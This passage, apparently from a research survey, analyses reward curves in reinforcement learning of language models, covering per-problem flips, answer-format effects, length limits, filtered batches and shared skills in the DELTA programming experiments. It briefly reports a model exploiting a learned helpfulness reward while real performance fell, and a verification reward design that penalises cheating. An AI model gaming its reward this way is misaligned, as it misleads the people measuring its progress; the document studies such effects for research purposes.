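The evidence supports the first half of "first success, then flip" better than the second. A model needs a correct rollout on a problem to learn from that problem's reward, as the experiment with the arbitrary answer shows, but pass rates can also rise through training on other problems. A first success doesn't reliably lead to a flip. Some problems improve very slowly afterward, and some may have a correct answer in one test and none in the next even though the underlying pass rate hasn't changed.

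The shape of each problem's learning curve is harder to judge because these studies mostly measured something else. Zhu and colleagues recorded whether any of 64 attempts succeeded, so a problem with a pass rate of 2% usually counted as solved. Chakma and colleagues fitted a straight line to each problem's results, which came from an average of seven visits, or about 53 rollouts, over the whole run. Chen, He and Zhao plotted averages over groups of problems, which would blend many sharp rises at different times into a gradual one.

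The number of rollouts needed depends on which part of the curve one wants to see. The table gives approximate numbers for an 80% chance of detecting a change between two tests, using an ordinary significance test at the 5% level.

| Change in pass rate | Rollouts needed in each test |
|---|---|
| 10% to 50% | 17 |
| 1% to 5% | 280 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1,100 |
| 1% to 2% | 2,300 |

Sixteen rollouts at each of several checkpoints would usually be enough to distinguish a problem whose pass rate jumps from near 0% to near 100% from one whose pass rate climbs evenly over the whole run. They would not show whether the pass rate was constant before the jump or grew slowly from 1% to 5%. The growth equations' most distinctive prediction is about this early period.

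Pooling rollouts from neighbouring checkpoints can help, but it makes the timing of changes less precise. Averaging over different problems is riskier because they flip at different times. A direct test would choose the problems before training and measure them with new rollouts, so that luck in the first test didn't look like a change later. Running 280 rollouts on each of 100 problems at 20 checkpoints would take 560,000 rollouts, about half as many as Chen, Zheng and colleagues used for training in their entire 20-pass run.

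## How individual curves add up to the average reward

Even if every problem flips abruptly, the average reward can rise slowly. Suppose each pass rate follows the same steep logistic curve and only the flip times differ. If $T_j$ is the flip time of problem $j$ and $s$ sets how long the rise takes, the average over $N$ problems is

$$\bar p(t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(t-T_j)/s}}.$$

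With $s=10$ steps, each problem goes from 10% to 90% in $2s\ln 9\approx 44$ steps. If all the problems flip at the same step, the average also takes 44 steps. If the flip times follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 200 steps, the average takes about 515 steps.

The larger figure, 515 steps, comes from adding variances. The logistic curve has a standard deviation of $\pi s/\sqrt3\approx 18$ steps, so the combined standard deviation is $\sqrt{200^2+18^2}\approx 201$ steps, and a normal cumulative curve rises from 10% to 90% over 2.56 standard deviations. Instantaneous flips would give 513 steps, so the steepness of the individual curves hardly matters unless the flips are close together. If the flip times had a standard deviation of 20 steps, the average would take about 68 steps to rise from 10% to 90%.

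Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, builds a general theory on a similar sum. A learner meets situation $k$ with probability $w_k$ and has mastered it by time $t$ with probability $q_k(t)$, so its overall level is $\sum_k w_k q_k(t)$. In the simplest version, the learner fully masters each situation in one step, the first time it comes up. With $K$ equally common situations, the expected level is still a smooth curve, $1-(1-1/K)^t$, which is steepest at the start. Novikov concludes that the shape of a learning curve mostly reflects which situations the learner meets and how often, and reveals little about the learner's internal workings. The theory leaves out transfer between situations, which is a serious omission for language models.

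Abrupt steps can add up to a power law. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) analyses a toy problem made of separate skills. Skill $k$ appears with frequency proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, and the model finishes learning each skill before starting the next. Learning skill $k$ removes about $\alpha/k$ of the remaining error, and the wait for the next skill is about $(\alpha+1)/k$ of the time elapsed so far. The ratio of these two fractions is about $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$ for every skill, so the error falls as $t^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$. With $\alpha=1$, the twentieth skill removes only about 5% of the remaining error, which would be hard to see on a plot.

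A steep average curve is more informative about individual problems than a smooth one, because an average can't rise faster than the fastest-rising curve in it. When Sun and colleagues' model went from under 1% fully correct programs to nearly 100%, almost every problem must have gone from rarely solved to nearly always solved. In their bouncing-ball run, where the reward jumped from near zero to 0.7, at least 40% of the problems must have ended with pass rates of one half or more.

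A flat average is less informative, since gains on some problems can cancel losses on others. In the 20-pass run by Chen, Zheng and colleagues, some problems became solvable during training and later stopped being solvable, but pass@256 reflected only the net change.

### Where the spread in flip times comes from

Problems with different starting pass rates go from mostly failed to mostly solved at different times, and the growth equations give very different estimates of the gaps between those times. The table shows how long a problem takes to reach a pass rate of one half under each equation. The units differ between rows, so the last column gives the length of a single problem's rise for comparison.

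| Growth equation | $p_0=0.1$ | $p_0=0.01$ | $p_0=0.001$ | Rise from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-centred advantages | 13 | 108 | 1,013 | 26.6 |
| Logistic | 2.2 | 4.6 | 6.9 | 4.4 |

On the logistic curve, a problem that starts at a 0.1% pass rate flips 4.7 units later than one that starts at 10%, a delay about as long as one rise. The average over an equal mix of problems starting at 10%, 1% and 0.1% would rise from 10% to 90% in about 6.8 units, not much longer than a single problem takes. With mean-centred advantages, the problem that starts at 1% flips long after the one that starts at 10% has finished rising, and the one that starts at 0.1% flips about 900 units after the 1% problem.

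Under the mean-centred equation, a sharp jump in average reward is unlikely to come from many problems happening to flip at the same time. For hard problems, the flip time is roughly proportional to $1/p_0$, where $p_0$ is the starting pass rate. Problems that start near 1% flip within the length of one rise only if their starting pass rates are all between about 0.9% and 1.15%, and near 0.1% the band is narrower. Even if the jump only has to look short next to the plateau before it, with the flips spread over no more than a tenth of the wait, the starting pass rates have to be within about 10% of one another. Problems from a single generator might be that similar, but an ordinary collection of mathematics problems would not be, so a sharp jump in its average reward suggests a common cause, such as a skill that many of the problems require.

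Problems with the same starting pass rate can still flip at different times, because luck affects how soon correct answers appear. If every problem started at 0.1%, was sampled in groups of 16, and became reliable after one success, the share of flipped problems after $t$ visits to each would be about $1-e^{-t/63}$. This curve has no plateau and takes around 136 visits to go from 10% to 90%.

Chance has less effect on the relative timing of learning if each problem needs many successes. In the earlier example, where each mixed group doubles the odds, a problem takes 127 visits on average to reach a pass rate of 10%, with a standard deviation of about 73. If each mixed group raises the odds by only 10%, the average is about 700 visits and the standard deviation about 150. The standard deviation therefore falls from 57% of the average to 22%. So a single decisive success makes individual curves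 steeper but also spreads them out more relative to the average learning time, which makes a jump in the average reward less likely.

Learning curves vary widely between problems in real runs. Chakma and colleagues tracked 586 easy problems, 159 learnable ones and 156 that earlier work had labelled unlearnable. The easy problems made up 65% of the total but accounted for 90% of the rise in reward, calculated by multiplying the number of problems in each group by the group's average slope. The average curve therefore mostly reflects the easy problems, and a late change on the hard ones could easily go unnoticed.

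The same spread appears in *DeepSeek-R1*, which divides 500 MATH test problems into the dataset's five difficulty levels. DeepSeek-R1-Zero quickly reached 90% to 95% accuracy on levels 1 to 3. Over the run, its accuracy rose from about 78% to 95% on level 4 and from about 55% to 90% on level 5. People assigned these levels, so they match the model's pass rates only loosely. Each level's accuracy is also an average over problems that may have improved at different times.

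### The averaging problem in psychology

Psychologists had the opposite problem. Their group curves were smooth, and some concluded that learning itself was gradual. *Slow or sudden*, a review for neuroscientists, traces the objection to this inference back to Krechevsky, who argued in the 1930s that valid information about behaviour comes only from studying individuals. In the 1950s, Estes warned that infinitely many sets of individual curves could produce the same mean curve. *Slow or sudden* argues that averaging over animals hides how quickly many of them go from novice to expert.

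In category learning, for example, people who must sort objects by an unstated rule may discover it suddenly, but at different points in the session. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* explains that the average at each stage then mixes people who have the rule with people who don't, so its gradual rise describes neither group. The paper also applies this criticism to earlier studies of humans, macaques and pigeons by one of its own contributors.

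Donner and Hardy (2015), in *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, checked this with 25,280 individual curves of 500 measurements each, from four cognitive tasks. Averages over people typically follow a smooth power law, but several power laws joined together fitted the individual curves significantly better than a single one, even after a correction for the extra complexity. At the joins, performance usually dropped briefly and then rose above its earlier level, as one might expect when someone switches to a better strategy.

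But some individual curves rise gradually. The psychologist Harris fitted curves to individual rats' trial-by-trial responses in a conditioning experiment. Responding often began late, then increased fairly gradually. A model in which an association grows smoothly, and the rat responds only once it passes a threshold, fitted each rat's data equally well. A late start can therefore come from steady growth that has no visible effect at first, much as a pass rate can grow from 0.01% to 0.1% without visibly changing the plotted reward.

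### What smooth fits to large runs can show

Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-shaped formula, $1/(1+(C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^B)$, to average pass rates. If problems flip instantly, this formula gives the share of the eventually solved problems that have flipped by compute $C$, and the logarithms of the flip times follow a logistic distribution. Compute must grow by a factor of $81^{1/B}$ to go from 10% to 90% of the gain. With their final recipe, $B$ was 2.01 in a comparison of 16,000-GPU-hour runs, so the middle 80% of the flips would be spread over a ninefold range of compute. The smooth average is therefore compatible with abrupt flips on every problem, as long as the flips are widely scattered.

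It is equally compatible with a gradual rise on every problem. The fitted ceiling for the recipe was a pass rate of 0.61, which could mean that 39% of the problems never flip or that the model ends up solving a typical problem 61% of the time. The evaluations included 16 rollouts per problem, which could help settle this, but the fits use only the averages. The test problems were held out from training, so any flips among them came from training on other problems.

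Cheng and colleagues found that the formula and a straight line in the logarithm of compute both described the observed range well. The result was similar when they fitted both to the first 200 steps and extended them to step 350. A sum of flips can also produce the straight line. If starting pass rates are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale and flip times are proportional to $1/p_0$, equal numbers of problems flip in each doubling of training time, so the average rises by the same amount with each doubling.

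*EdgeBench* (2026), which studies how agents improve their scores by learning from their environments, gives the log-sigmoid a different meaning. Writing $y$ for the score as a share of its maximum, the curve obeys

$$\frac{dy}{d\ln C}=B\,y(1-y).$$

The paper interprets $y$ as ability the agent can reuse to make further progress, and $1-y$ as what remains to be gained. On this view, the total follows its own growth law, in which past successes help with new ones. The evidence is that agents that carried information forward did better than repeated independent attempts with the same budget, and that the curve for independent attempts fitted worse. This counts against one simple model of independent successes, but it doesn't rule out a sum of individual flips, because such a sum satisfies exactly the same equation if the flip times have the right distribution.

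### Learning the answer format

Average reward can rise suddenly even if the model gets no better at solving problems. A checker usually looks for the final answer in a fixed place, often a box command in the mathematical markup, and a correct answer anywhere else may score 0. If the model puts its answer in the box with probability $b$, and boxed answers to problem $j$ are correct with probability $c_j$, then the pass rate is roughly $b\,c_j$. A small $b$ makes every problem look hard. Because all the problems share $b$, their pass rates rise together when training raises it, as a jump in average reward requires.

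*Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026) separates the two factors for a multilingual model whose accuracy on 5,000 MATH problems rose from 51.0% to 85.8%. The share of answers that were boxed rose from 55.2% to 91.6%, while accuracy among boxed answers rose only from 91.1% to 92.6%. The change in boxing accounts for 95.2% of the gain. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports 94% for the same rise, calculated by changing only the mix of boxed and unboxed answers. The model could have learned to solve some problems at the same time as it learned to box their answers, so neither figure proves that it already had the right answers when it left them unboxed.

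Replacing the reward gives a more direct test. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model with a reward for correct formatting alone. For about the first 15 steps, which accounted for about 85% of the total improvement, its test accuracy matched that of a model rewarded for correct answers. The format-only run then levelled off. After training on the larger dataset, its best reported average over three test sets was 51.6%, compared with 53.0% for the correctness reward and 36.6% before training. With a Llama model, the format reward produced a smaller share of the gain, raising the average from 18.7% to 30.4%, while the correctness reward raised it to 38.7%.

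These rises came right at the start of training. Format could explain a jump after hundreds of flat steps only if the model very rarely produced readable answers at first. This could happen if the format were unfamiliar and using it earned no separate reward, but a few readable answers in the first batches would rule out this explanation.

"Format" can also mean a way of solving the problem. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on several sets of worked solutions, some written as code and some as prose. They then used reinforcement learning on grade-school problems and recorded how often the model used each style and how accurate it was in each. A 150-million-parameter model switched almost entirely to one style of code within the first pass through the data, and its accuracy rose most during the same period. The average can jump because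 the model uses a better method more often, even if it gets no better at any method. With a different mix of initial training data, the model settled on a less accurate style and its overall accuracy fell.

Answer format rarely explains all of the improvement. In the one-problem experiments by Wang, Yang and colleagues, test accuracy closely followed the number of boxed answers, but on three benchmarks it kept rising after that number levelled off.

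Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measures the effect without retraining by scoring the same saved answers with two extraction programs, one from public evaluation code and one that accepts any clearly stated answer, boxed or not. Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, compared before and after reinforcement learning, the average gain on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics was 22.5 points with the public code and 4.0 with the more lenient program. About 82% of the reported gain therefore came from a change in format. On free-form mathematics, where both models in a pair already boxed nearly all their answers, there was almost no format gain even with programs that read only the box. A 32-billion-parameter pair trained with another recipe also showed almost none, so the 82% figure can't be assumed to hold for other models.

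### Changes to the length limit, the reward or the metric

A rollout that reaches the length limit before giving an answer scores 0, so raising the limit can lift the reward at once with no change to the weights. This happened with DeepSeek-R1-Zero at step 8,200, when its answers also became much longer. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the word "wait", which often marks the point where the model reconsiders its reasoning, was nearly absent early on, occasional between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and much more frequent after step 8,000. The paper interprets this as a new form of reflection emerging. The timing weakens that interpretation, because the limit was raised at almost the same moment and gave the model far more room to reconsider.

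Models can also learn to finish within a fixed token limit. *What Outcome RL Buys* tests three training recipes with a limit of 24,000 tokens and divides the gains into finishing more often, solving problems more reliably and solving problems that the models could not solve before.

| Recipe | Total gain (points) | Finishing | Reliability | New problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 5.1 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 0.4 |
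| DeepMath | 8.4 | 2.5 | 5.2 | 0.7 |
| AReaL | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.8 | −0.1 |

Finishing more answers accounts for 30% to 63% of the gain, even though the starting model already finished 94%. Finishing would matter more in a run with a tighter limit.

Changing the reward partway through a run also makes the curve misleading, because the values before and after the change measure different things. The second stage of reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1 lasted 1,700 steps and included rewards for human preferences only in the last 400. A plot of its total reward could therefore shift at step 1,300 without any change in reasoning. Even an unchanged reward can mislead if the model learns to exploit it. *DeepSeek-R1* shows a run in which a learned reward for helpfulness kept rising while performance on programming contests fell.

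An all-or-nothing score can make steady progress look sudden. Suppose a solution has 20 steps, and the model gets each one right independently with probability $q$. The chance of a fully correct solution is $q^{20}$, which is 1% when $q=0.80$, 12% at 0.90, 36% at 0.95 and 82% at 0.99. Novikov makes the same point about the "emergent" abilities of large language models, which can appear to improve smoothly when measured on a continuous scale. In RLVR, however, the all-or-nothing score is usually also the training reward. While $q$ is low, nearly every group has zero advantage, so the model does learn slowly during the plateau.

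Pass@k adds its own threshold. With 64 attempts, pass@k rises from 10% to 90% as the pass rate rises from 0.16% to 3.5%, so the "zero-to-one" jumps that Zhu and colleagues count can happen while the average reward barely changes.

### When the plot leaves out some of the problems

Dynamic sampling, which fills each batch with mixed groups only, distorts the training reward if the program computes the average after filtering. For a problem with pass rate $p$, the average reward in its mixed groups is

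$$\frac{p-p^G}{1-p^G-(1-p)^G}.$$

With groups of eight, filtering out zero-advantage groups makes a 1% pass rate appear as 12.9% in the groups that remain, and a 99% pass rate appear as 87.1%. Problems with pass rates near one half also appear far more often in those groups than very easy or very hard ones. Switching on the filter partway through a run on hard problems would therefore make the plotted reward jump immediately.

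The distortion can also hide progress or make it look like a decline. For example, half the problems in a dataset might have a pass rate of 1%, while the pass rate on the other half rises from 50% to 99% and then to 99.9%.

| Pass rate of the improving half | True average | Average over mixed groups |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25.5% | 47.3% |
| 99% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 99.9% | 50.5% | 19.9% |

The true average reward nearly doubles while the plotted average barely changes. The plotted average then falls by 30 points, even though the model has not got worse at any problem, because the mastered problems drop out of the batch and leave mostly hard ones.

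Khatri and colleagues used a milder filter, which leaves zero-advantage groups out of the update without sampling replacements. They also permanently removed problems from later passes once the model had solved them at least 90% of the time. Removing these problems would lower the average reward on training batches at the start of a new pass, even though the model had not become less able. Their fitted curves avoid the effects of both the filter and the removals because they don't use training batches.

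### Logs that separate the causes

The average reward alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, but the data needed to do so are easy to keep. The most useful record is the full text of every rollout on a fixed set of problems at regular checkpoints, along with its length and whether it finished.

| Possible cause of the jump | What to log | Expected result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
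| Many problems flip together | Pass rate of each problem | Large rises on some problems and little change on others, or a full rise on nearly all |
| Answer format | Share of answers the checker can read, and accuracy among them | The readable share jumps and the accuracy among readable answers doesn't |
| Length limit | Share of unfinished rollouts | One checkpoint scores differently under the old and new limits |
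| Changed reward | Saved rollouts from both sides of the change | The jump disappears when one rule scores them all |
| All-or-nothing score | Partial score, such as the share of tests passed | The partial score rises steadily through the jump |
| Filtered batches | Rewards of all rollouts, including discarded ones | The unfiltered average doesn't jump |

More than one row can apply to the same jump, and two of the tests are incomplete. If a model learns a new method and a new format together, the readable share will jump even though the model's problem-solving also improved, so Lyu's second extraction program is useful. A partial score may also miss the relevant progress, because a program with one wrong idea can fail every test case until the model corrects that idea.

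It takes more care to tell a burst of flips from a small improvement on every problem, because measured pass rates also change by chance. Suppose the average over 1,000 problems rises from 20% to 30% between two checkpoints, with 16 rollouts per problem at each. The researcher can split each set of 16 into two halves, measure each problem's change in each half, and multiply the two changes. The random errors in the halves are independent, so they cancel on average, and the mean product across problems estimates the average squared change in the true pass rate. This would be about 0.10 if 100 problems went from never solved to always solved, but about 0.01 if every problem improved by 10 percentage points. The sampling error would be around 0.002, so the researcher could distinguish the two cases without a precise curve for any single problem.

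To see the typical shape of a flip, a researcher can shift each problem's curve so that the flips line up, then average the curves. Psychologists use the same method for learners who master a task at different times. The researcher again needs to split the rollouts, using one half to locate each flip and the other to draw the curve. If the same rollouts were used for both, a group of eight with unusually many successes by chance would often be taken as the flip, and even a slowly improving problem would seem to jump at that point.

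## Why problems that share a skill are solved together

All the problems in a run train the same weights, so problems that depend on the same procedure can go from rarely solved to usually solved at about the same time, even when their starting pass rates differ widely. The average reward can then jump without these problems having been learned together by chance.

### How one problem changes another's pass rate

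A small change $\Delta\theta$ in the weights changes the pass rate of problem $j$ by about $\nabla p_j\cdot\Delta\theta$. Suppose the change comes from a group of answers to a different problem, $i$. With mean-centred advantages, plain gradient steps and learning rate $\eta$, it averages $\eta(1-1/G)\nabla p_i$. If $c_i$ is the contrast $m_+-m_-$ for problem $i$, then $\nabla p_i=p_i(1-p_i)\,c_i$, and the expected change in the log-odds of problem $j$ is about

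$$\eta\left(1-\tfrac1G\right)p_i(1-p_i)\,(c_i\cdot c_j).$$

The pass rate of problem $j$ doesn't appear in this expression, so a problem the model has never solved can get as large a push as one it often solves, if another problem with a similar contrast produces mixed groups.

*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) and *TraPO* (2025) use the same kind of first-order expansion. To work out whether training on one question helps with another, *TraPO* assumes that correct answers to the two questions have aligned gradients, that incorrect answers also have aligned gradients, and that the gradients of correct and incorrect answers are nearly orthogonal. These assumptions are plausible for two problems with the same solution method. But Suk and Duan point out that one update direction can suit some problems and not others, and Chen, He and Zhao found little similarity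 between the gradients of unlearnable problems.

An extreme case shows how strongly sharing a skill can synchronise flips. Suppose half the problems start at a pass rate of 1% and half at 0.1%. Each update shifts the log-odds of every problem by the same amount, which is the average of the shifts that the problems would produce separately under the mean-centred growth equation.

| | Problems starting at 1% flip at | Problems starting at 0.1% flip at | Gap |
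|---|---|---|---|
| Each problem learns separately | 108 | 1,013 | 905 |
| All problems share every update | 195 | 208 | 13 |

The easier problems flip later than they would alone, because the harder half contributes little to the shared updates. But once the easier problems start improving quickly, they regularly produce mixed groups, and the resulting updates improve the harder problems too. The remaining gap of 13 units is about half the time a single problem takes to rise from 10% to 90%. Real problems share only some of the skills they require, so their flips should fall between the two rows.

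*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on a single mathematics problem improved results in subjects far from mathematics. Such broad improvement is weaker evidence of a shared skill because, as with the sail problem, some of it could come from learning the answer format.

### The DELTA experiment

The steepest jump on record comes from DELTA, a set of programming problems that Sun and colleagues built for their experiments. Some of the problems are based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the sequence of colours on their tapes. The researchers invented a text language for these factories, with two kinds of working part. One removes a colour from the front of the tape and branches on it, and the other adds a colour to the end. Because the language was new, the model couldn't have memorised solutions written in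 it.

In the HAS family, the factory must accept a robot if its tape contains a given run of colours, such as blue-red-red-red. The family has 742 training problems and 100 test problems. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct produced no fully correct program in 128 attempts per problem. Over 100 test problems, having no successes would put the average pass rate below about 0.02%, with 95% confidence.

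Two published answers to the blue-red-red-red problem, one from before training and one from after, suggest what the family has in common. The earlier program rejects a robot at the first wrong colour, so it accepts only tapes that begin with the pattern. The later program tracks how much of the pattern has matched so far, and when a colour doesn't fit, it falls back to an earlier point and continues scanning. The same method, with different colours, solves every problem in the family.

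On this family of problems, training with only the all-or-nothing reward failed. Using that reward after a warm-up that rewarded the share of tests passed led to a 450-step plateau and then a jump to nearly 100%. Sun and colleagues also tried rewarding the share of tests passed throughout training. That reward rose at first but levelled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of programs fully correct. All three runs used 48 problems and 16 rollouts per problem at every step.

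The failed program above suggests why partial credit levelled off. A factory that checks for the pattern only at the start of the tape still gives the right verdict on many tapes, so it can get a good partial score without the key idea.

### How much signal the plateau contained

Success rates of zero and 0.5% look the same on a curve drawn on a scale from 0 to 100%, but the difference is large for training. If all the problems have the same pass rate $p$ and each is attempted 16 times, the expected number of mixed groups in a batch of 48 is $48\,(1-(1-p)^{16}-p^{16})$.

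| Pass rate | Mixed groups per batch | Batches with none | Mixed groups in 450 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.08 | 93% | 35 |
| 0.1% | 0.8 | 46% | 343 |
| 0.5% | 3.7 | 2% | about 1,660 |

At an average pass rate of 0.1% or 0.5%, there was still a little training signal during the plateau. There would be fewer mixed groups if successes were concentrated on a few problems. For example, the average could be 0.5% because 1% of the problems had pass rates of one half and the rest had pass rates of zero, which would give only about one mixed group every two batches.

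An abrupt jump fits a starting success rate of 0.1% or less, if the whole family behaves like one problem that follows the GRPO growth equation. With groups of 16, a success rate that starts at 0.1% and takes 450 steps to reach 1% needs only about 50 more to reach 10% and another 20 or so to reach 90%. A rate that starts at 0.5% and also takes 450 steps to reach 1% needs about 450 more to reach 10%, which would hardly look like a jump.

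The same equation suggests that the all-or-nothing reward alone might have worked with more training. The wait is roughly proportional to $1/p_0$, so a family that needs 450 steps from a starting success rate of 0.1% would need about 2,400 from 0.02%. Sun and colleagues report that 1,000 steps took about three days on 16 high-end processors, so few researchers would run 2,400. We can't be sure that the warm-up worked by shortening this wait, because the published rates of under 0.01% during partial-credit training and under 1% afterwards don't show how much it raised the chance of a full solution.

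### Evidence that the problems learned from one another

Each training problem in the HAS family came up about once every 15 steps, so a 450-step plateau gave each problem 29 visits and about 466 rollouts. If the pass rate had stayed at 0.1%, 63% of the problems would have had no correct answer during the plateau. Yet the model eventually solved nearly all of them, and Sun and colleagues report that the trained model could solve the whole family, including test problems it had never trained on. Separate learning on each problem can't explain success on the test problems.

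The argument is even stronger for the bouncing-ball run. Its training set had 6,000 problems, 1,000 from each of six families that varied features such as gravity, rotation and the number of balls. By the time the reward jumped, at about step 200, the program had drawn 9,600 problems, so the average problem had come up 1.6 times. With success rates near zero, hardly any problem could have gone from unsolved to solved because of its own rewards, so most of the rise must have come from training on other problems.

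Nearly every HAS problem must have flipped during the rise, but Sun and colleagues published only averages over families. We can't tell from these whether the problems flipped at the same step or one after another, or whether a few easier ones flipped first. Six separate jumps could also go unnoticed in the bouncing-ball average, since one fully solved family would raise it by only 17 percentage points.

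Per-problem logs would show the order in which the problems flipped. They would be more informative if the researchers also held some problems out of the updates and sampled answers to them every few steps. If those problems flipped together with the training problems, the cause would have to be the shared weights. The training rollouts are too sparse for this comparison, since each HAS problem would come up only three or four times in a 50-step rise.

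Sun and colleagues again saw a long plateau and then a sudden rise when they trained a 14-billion-parameter Nemotron model on the HAS family, and when they trained the original Qwen model on REGEX, a family in which the tape must match a more general pattern. Performance in the REGEX run later collapsed. The published settings list a single random seed, so it isn't clear how much the timing of the jump would vary between runs.

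Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues also describe "sudden, shared transitions" across the rules in their text puzzles. The largest model they trained by reinforcement learning had only 85 million parameters. They looked at a 7-billion-parameter model too, but it couldn't yet play whole games reliably enough to be trained this way.

### When partial credit helps

Partial credit lets the model learn from a group of wrong answers, and it can help even when the starting model sometimes succeeds. On the REGEX family, a 100-step warm-up with partial credit made later progress faster and steadier than training with the all-or-nothing reward throughout.

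The warm-up failed on a harder family called PREPEND, in which the factory must put given colours at the front of the tape. Factories can add colours only at the end, so a solution has to cycle the rest of the tape round behind the new colours. The share of tests passed rose a little and levelled off, but the model never produced a fully correct program, so better partial scores don't necessarily bring a model closer to the idea it needs.

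In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared partial credit with an all-or-nothing reward in program verification. The model writes a program and a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification, and a verifier breaks the proof into separate obligations. The partial-credit reward was the weighted share of obligations met, plus a bonus of 2 for a complete proof and penalties for cheating. The researchers fixed the list of obligations before each attempt so that the model couldn't raise its score by setting itself easier ones.

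A 35-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on problems in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The table shows the share of held-out problems whose solutions passed verification, for the best checkpoint from each run.

| Training | Code and proof | Proof only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1% | 67.4% |
| All-or-nothing reward | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| Partial credit with bonus | 93.5% | 76.7% |

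Partial credit made a large difference when the model had to write both the code and the proof, and almost none when it had to write only the proof. Ma and colleagues attribute the gap to groups in which every attempt failed. The comparison was close to controlled because the runs used the same number of steps and the same settings. However, each code-writing run also used a helper model to repair proofs, and the helper in the all-or-nothing run was trained with the all-or-nothing reward. The starting model also already solved about two thirds of the problems, so the experiment tests whether partial credit helps with the remaining failures, not whether it can end a long plateau.

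The bonus may also explain why Ma and colleagues could keep partial credit throughout training, whereas in DELTA training with partial credit stalled. When the reward is the share of tests passed, a fully correct program scores only 0.1 more than one that passes 90% of the tests. In Ma and colleagues' system, a complete proof scores at least 2 and an honest partial one at most 1, so the incentive to finish remains strong.

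Other forms of intermediate reward can fail completely. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied a search problem in which ten branches of ten nodes spread from a centre, and the model must find the path to a given endpoint. Their 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model never sampled a correct answer. One method they tried scores each reasoning step by how much it changes the success rate of continuations sampled from that point, so if every continuation fails, every step scores zero.

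Prakash and Buvanesh then used stronger models to sample the continuations. This gave nonzero scores to more than half the steps, but the model in training still solved nothing and often filled its answers with repeated text. They suspect that the stronger models worked too differently from it for the scores to be useful.

Sun and colleagues tried two other ways to shorten the plateau. In experience replay, the program saved correct answers and added up to three of them to the group when the same problem came up again. The jump came earlier, but reward rose more slowly afterward than with standard training. Adding feedback, where the program showed the model its failed tests and let it continue writing, also made the jump come earlier but made training less stable. The model often kept its wrong solution even after seeing why it had failed.

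### Which problems help one another

DELTA tests whether related problems matter more than easy ones. Sun and colleagues first trained the model on three basic Manufactoria families. They then trained one copy on REGEX and another on COMPR, which requires comparing binary numbers, before training both on HAS. REGEX and COMPR were about equally difficult for four existing language models. The copy trained on REGEX solved nearly all the HAS problems, while the copy trained on COMPR levelled off at a low pass rate. REGEX and HAS both involve matching patterns, so the result is consistent with a shared procedure, although it rests on one pair of families.

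Prakash and Buvanesh found a similar contrast. When they added an equal number of graphs with five branches of five nodes to the training set, the model learned the ten-by-ten graphs with no change to the algorithm. A model trained only on the five-by-five graphs solved about 65% of the ten-by-ten ones. Adding graphs with two branches of five nodes didn't help, because the model learned to check only two branches before answering. It also didn't help to add graphs with five branches of two nodes, which the model could solve by looking up a single connection. In both cases, the average reward levelled off near 0.5 because the model solved only the easy half of the training set. A mixture of all four types worked. Huang and colleagues connect plateaus in such mixtures to the size of the gaps between difficulty levels.

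The benefit fades as problems become less alike. After training on the simplest bouncing-ball problems, Sun and colleagues' model solved 70% to 85% of new problems at the same level, 50% to 75% at the next, 15% to 50% at the one after that, and under 10% of the hard ones. It also solved 60% to 70% of problems with some unseen combinations, such as a moving box with gravity, up from almost none before training. It still solved almost none of the special cases in which the ball repeats the same path forever.

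Problems that share skills can still become solvable in a definite order. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained Qwen models on Countdown puzzles with three or four numbers and sorted the solutions by pattern. They removed from training every puzzle based on the pattern A/B+C, including the pattern's four-number extensions. The 1.5-billion-parameter model learned the missing patterns anyway, first the three-number one, then the longer ones. Before training, the model could already write these patterns but very rarely used them on the right puzzles.

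The structure of a solution affected how reliably the models learned it. When the last operation was division, the 1.5-billion-parameter model was correct 88% of the time with patterns that divide one pair of numbers by another, such as (A+B)/(C+D). It was correct 77% of the time when the first part used three numbers and the second used one, but only 61% of the time when the first part used one and the second used three, which requires the model to commit to dividing before it has worked out the divisor. Park and colleagues also found that the model soon produced most five-number patterns at least once but took much longer to use them reliably. Their measurements are averages over patterns, not individual puzzles, but they suggest that shared arithmetic skills aren't enough to make the model start solving all the puzzles at the same time.

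### When final-answer rewards teach the right procedure

Shared updates can spread a bad method as easily as a good one. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) analyses when training finds the right method. In its theory, the model already has a fixed set of operations and must learn which to use at each of $S$ steps, with a reward that depends only on the final answer. The correct sequence is the same for every problem, so learning is fully shared by assumption.

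For an operation at a given step, they define the task-advantage ratio as

$$\rho=\frac{P(\text{success}\mid\text{operation chosen})}{P(\text{success}\mid\text{operation not chosen})}.$$

The expected change in the model's preference for that operation is proportional to

$$P(\text{chosen}\mid\text{success})\,\big(1-P(\text{chosen})\big)\left(1-\frac1\rho\right).$$

Training therefore reinforces an operation if choosing it makes success more likely ($\rho>1$) and suppresses it if choosing it makes success less likely ($\rho<1$). Whether the operation is part of the correct method matters only through its effect on the ratio $\rho$.

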